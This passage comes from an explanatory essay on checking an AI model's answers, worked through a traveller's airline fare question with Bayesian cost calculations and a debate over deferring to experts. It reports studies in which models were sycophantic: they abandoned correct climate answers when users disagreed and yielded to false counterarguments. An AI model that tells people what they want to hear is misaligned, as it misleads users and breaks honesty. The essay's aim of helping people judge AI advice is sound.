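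Asking "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" is worse, because it reveals which answer she expects. The UNESCO and UCL researchers took answers that 15 models had got right and challenged them, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct answers. Some models then agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

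It makes a retraction hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant withdraws 35 of every 100 right answers when a user objects, and 70 of every 100 wrong ones. If the traveller was 90 per cent confident in an answer, a retraction lowers the odds that it was right from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so she should still be about 82 per cent confident in it. If the assistant keeps its answer when she objects, her confidence should rise to about 95 per cent. But she doesn't know how often the assistant withdraws wrong answers, and the climate study couldn't measure this, because the researchers challenged only right answers. Developers could train a model never to change its answer when a user objects, but it would then keep its wrong answers too.

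An objection backed by an argument may be even more disruptive. Tom's Guide's *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure* describes work by Google DeepMind and UCL in which models were overconfident but quickly lost confidence when given a convincing counterargument, even a false one. Giving in to a bad argument isn't lying, despite the headline. If the traveller finds a page that seems to contradict the "yes", she can paste in both pages and ask which applies to her ticket, without saying which she prefers.

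### Asking again and asking another model

She can ask again in a new conversation, which removes the influence of anything she said in the first one unless the assistant remembers it. Asking again can also reveal that the answer varies by chance. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on AI tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, takes its title from this kind of inconsistency. She can also reverse the question and ask whether the airline requires people to apply before they fly. If the assistant answers "yes" to both versions, it has contradicted itself.

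Getting the same answer twice is weaker evidence than it feels, because the assistant often repeats its errors. If it repeats 98 of every 100 right answers and 75 of every 100 wrong ones, a second "yes" raises her confidence only from 90 to 92 per cent. A "no" is much more informative and would lower it to 42 per cent.

The answer can also depend on the language of the question. In the climate study, models averaged 88.6 per cent in English, 83.6 in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 in Urdu and 78.3 in Swahili. Someone who speaks both Swahili and English would therefore do well to ask in English too, and to look more closely if the answers differ.

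A different model will not share all the first one's faults. If two assistants are each right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, then an answer they agree on is right about 99 per cent of the time. But they may have been trained on the same pages, or found the same outdated page in a search. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's errors, an answer they agree on is right only about 94 per cent of the time. Models do share some errors. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it had published articles on those claims.

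Other evidence is more favourable. In a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they were less likely than search engines to pass these on uncritically, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Yazan likewise found that consulting further AI sources predicted higher accuracy, while using web search did not. People chose their own checks in that study, so those who consulted a second chatbot may simply have been more careful.

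These results don't show that a second chatbot is the best way to check a fare. Fact-checkers may have written at length about a well-known piece of propaganda, and a model can draw on that work. The fare rule has one authoritative source, so a second chatbot is useful mainly if it leads her there.

### Asking someone who is accountable

A clerk at the airline can catch an error that every model makes, such as one about a rule that changed yesterday. The clerk can also commit the airline to an answer, which the provider of a general-purpose assistant can't do.

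The clerk may still be wrong, either because she learned the rules at another airline or because she is reading from the same chatbot the traveller just used, so it helps to ask where she is looking up the answer. The traveller should also ask specifically about claims after travel, which Moffatt's call to Air Canada doesn't seem to have covered: "If I pay the full fare tonight, can I claim the reduction after I get home?" She should request the answer by email, so that she has a record if the claims department disagrees.

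### What the checks are worth in the fare example

Suppose assistants like hers are right about 90 per cent of such questions. If she relies on a wrong "yes", she loses a $600 reduction she could have had by applying before the flight. Reading the policy page takes time she values at $5. Phoning takes time she values at $30, but it settles the matter, since the clerk can book the reduced fare at once if the answer is no.

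Suppose also that the page appears to support 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and the page supports 855 of them. It also supports 20 of the 100 wrong ones. So

- if the page supports the answer, the probability that it is right is 855/875, or about 98 per cent
- if the page doesn't support it, the probability is 45/125, or 36 per cent

Her average costs are then

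- accepting the answer outright: 0.1 × $600 = $60
- calling at once: $30
- reading the page, and calling only if it doesn't support the answer: $5 + 0.125 × $30 + 0.02 × $600 = $20.75

If she finds support, the remaining risk costs her about $14 on average, which is less than the price of the call. If she finds none, it costs her $384 on average. The probability that the airline accepts late claims is then 36 per cent, which is easily low enough to justify the call, though too high for her to conclude that the airline refuses them.

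The best choice changes with the reliability of the assistant.

| Assistant's reliability | Accept outright | Read first, call without support | Call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $6.00 | $7.93 | $30.00 |
| 90% | $60.00 | $20.75 | $30.00 |
| 70% | $180.00 | $49.25 | $30.00 |

If the assistant's reliability is 70 per cent, support from the page would raise the probability only to about 92 per cent. The remaining risk would still cost her about $50 on average, so she should call no matter what the page shows, and reading it first wastes $5. With these costs, reading first is the best plan if the assistant's reliability is between about 84 and 98.6 per cent.

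The amount at stake matters in the same way. With a 90 per cent reliable assistant, she should accept the answer outright if a mistake would cost less than about $110, and call at once if it would cost more than about $1,060. These are averages, so someone who couldn't afford to lose $600 would have reason to call sooner.

The 20 per cent figure is the least certain. An assistant that searches the web may be wrong because it misread a confusing page, and the traveller may misread that page in the same way. If the page seemed to support more than about 36 per cent of wrong answers, the traveller would do better to call at once than to read the page first.

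### Replacing one's own evidence or adding to it

The calculation treats the assistant's answer as one piece of evidence and the page as another. This fits the total evidence view, on which an expert's testimony is one more reason to weigh with the others. Some philosophers, called preemptionists, think that an expert's testimony instead replaces a person's own reasons for and against a claim. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, a lecture at the University of Stuttgart, argues that whichever view is right about human experts, people should apply the total evidence view to AI advice, because only that secures meaningful human control.

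There is a case for preemptionism. Suppose a doctor is right 95 per cent of the time about a particular diagnosis and a patient's own hunches are right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds are almost 13 to one that the doctor is right. A patient who weighs both opinions correctly will therefore always side with the doctor, as will one who ignores the hunch. But people tend to give advice too little weight, so a patient who tries to weigh both opinions may do worse than one who defers.

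Löschke's argument from control doesn't answer this, because it is about who should decide, not which method gets more answers right. A better reason for the traveller to add the assistant's answer to her own evidence, rather than let it replace that evidence, is that she may know something the assistant doesn't. If she has opened the airline's current page and it rules out late claims, it would be absurd to ignore it because an assistant that may never have read the page said "yes". The case for replacing is strongest when the expert has already considered everything the other person knows. A user can rarely be sure that an assistant has done so, though pasting in what she has found makes this more likely.

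Adding also risks counting the same reason twice. If she typed "I can claim it afterwards, can't I?", a sycophantic "yes" may do little more than repeat her own guess. Löschke says that a credible AI adviser mustn't nudge people towards a course of action, tell them what they want to hear or pretend to expertise it doesn't have. The climate study suggests that models still tell people what they want to hear. Until they stop doing so, she should ask neutrally and bring in her own opinion afterwards.

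People who always defer to the assistant's judgment may also have little judgment of their own to add later. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged whether news items were real or fake. Conversations with an AI reduced their belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it.

### When checking is impossible or costs too much

Suppose the phone line is closed until morning, the flight leaves tomorrow evening and the last seats are selling tonight. The traveller can't settle the question tonight, but she may be able to reduce the cost of a mistake. If a refundable ticket costs $40 more, she can buy it now, call in the morning and rebook at the reduced fare if the "yes" was wrong. With the $30 call, this costs $70, slightly more than the average loss of $60 from accepting a 90 per cent reliable answer, so it isn't quite worth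 it if she has only the assistant's word. If she has also read the policy page and found no support for the answer, the average loss from accepting it is $384, and the refundable ticket is well worth buying.

Some answers can't be checked by looking them up or asking someone. She might ask how strictly this airline's staff enforce the deadline, which no published rule would show and a clerk might not admit. She then has only the assistant's record on similar questions, and should be no more confident than that record justifies. If little depends on the answer, she can still act on it without deciding whether it is true.

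Many answers aren't worth checking. If an assistant gives the wrong closing time for a café round the corner, the user wastes a five-minute walk, and looking it up would take nearly as long. But a check that isn't worthwhile for one answer can still help the user judge later ones, because it adds to her record of how often the assistant is right. She could check one answer in ten at random, since checking only the suspicious ones would make the assistant look worse than it is. If 18 of the first 20 she checks are right, her best estimate of the assistant's accuracy is 90 per cent, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.
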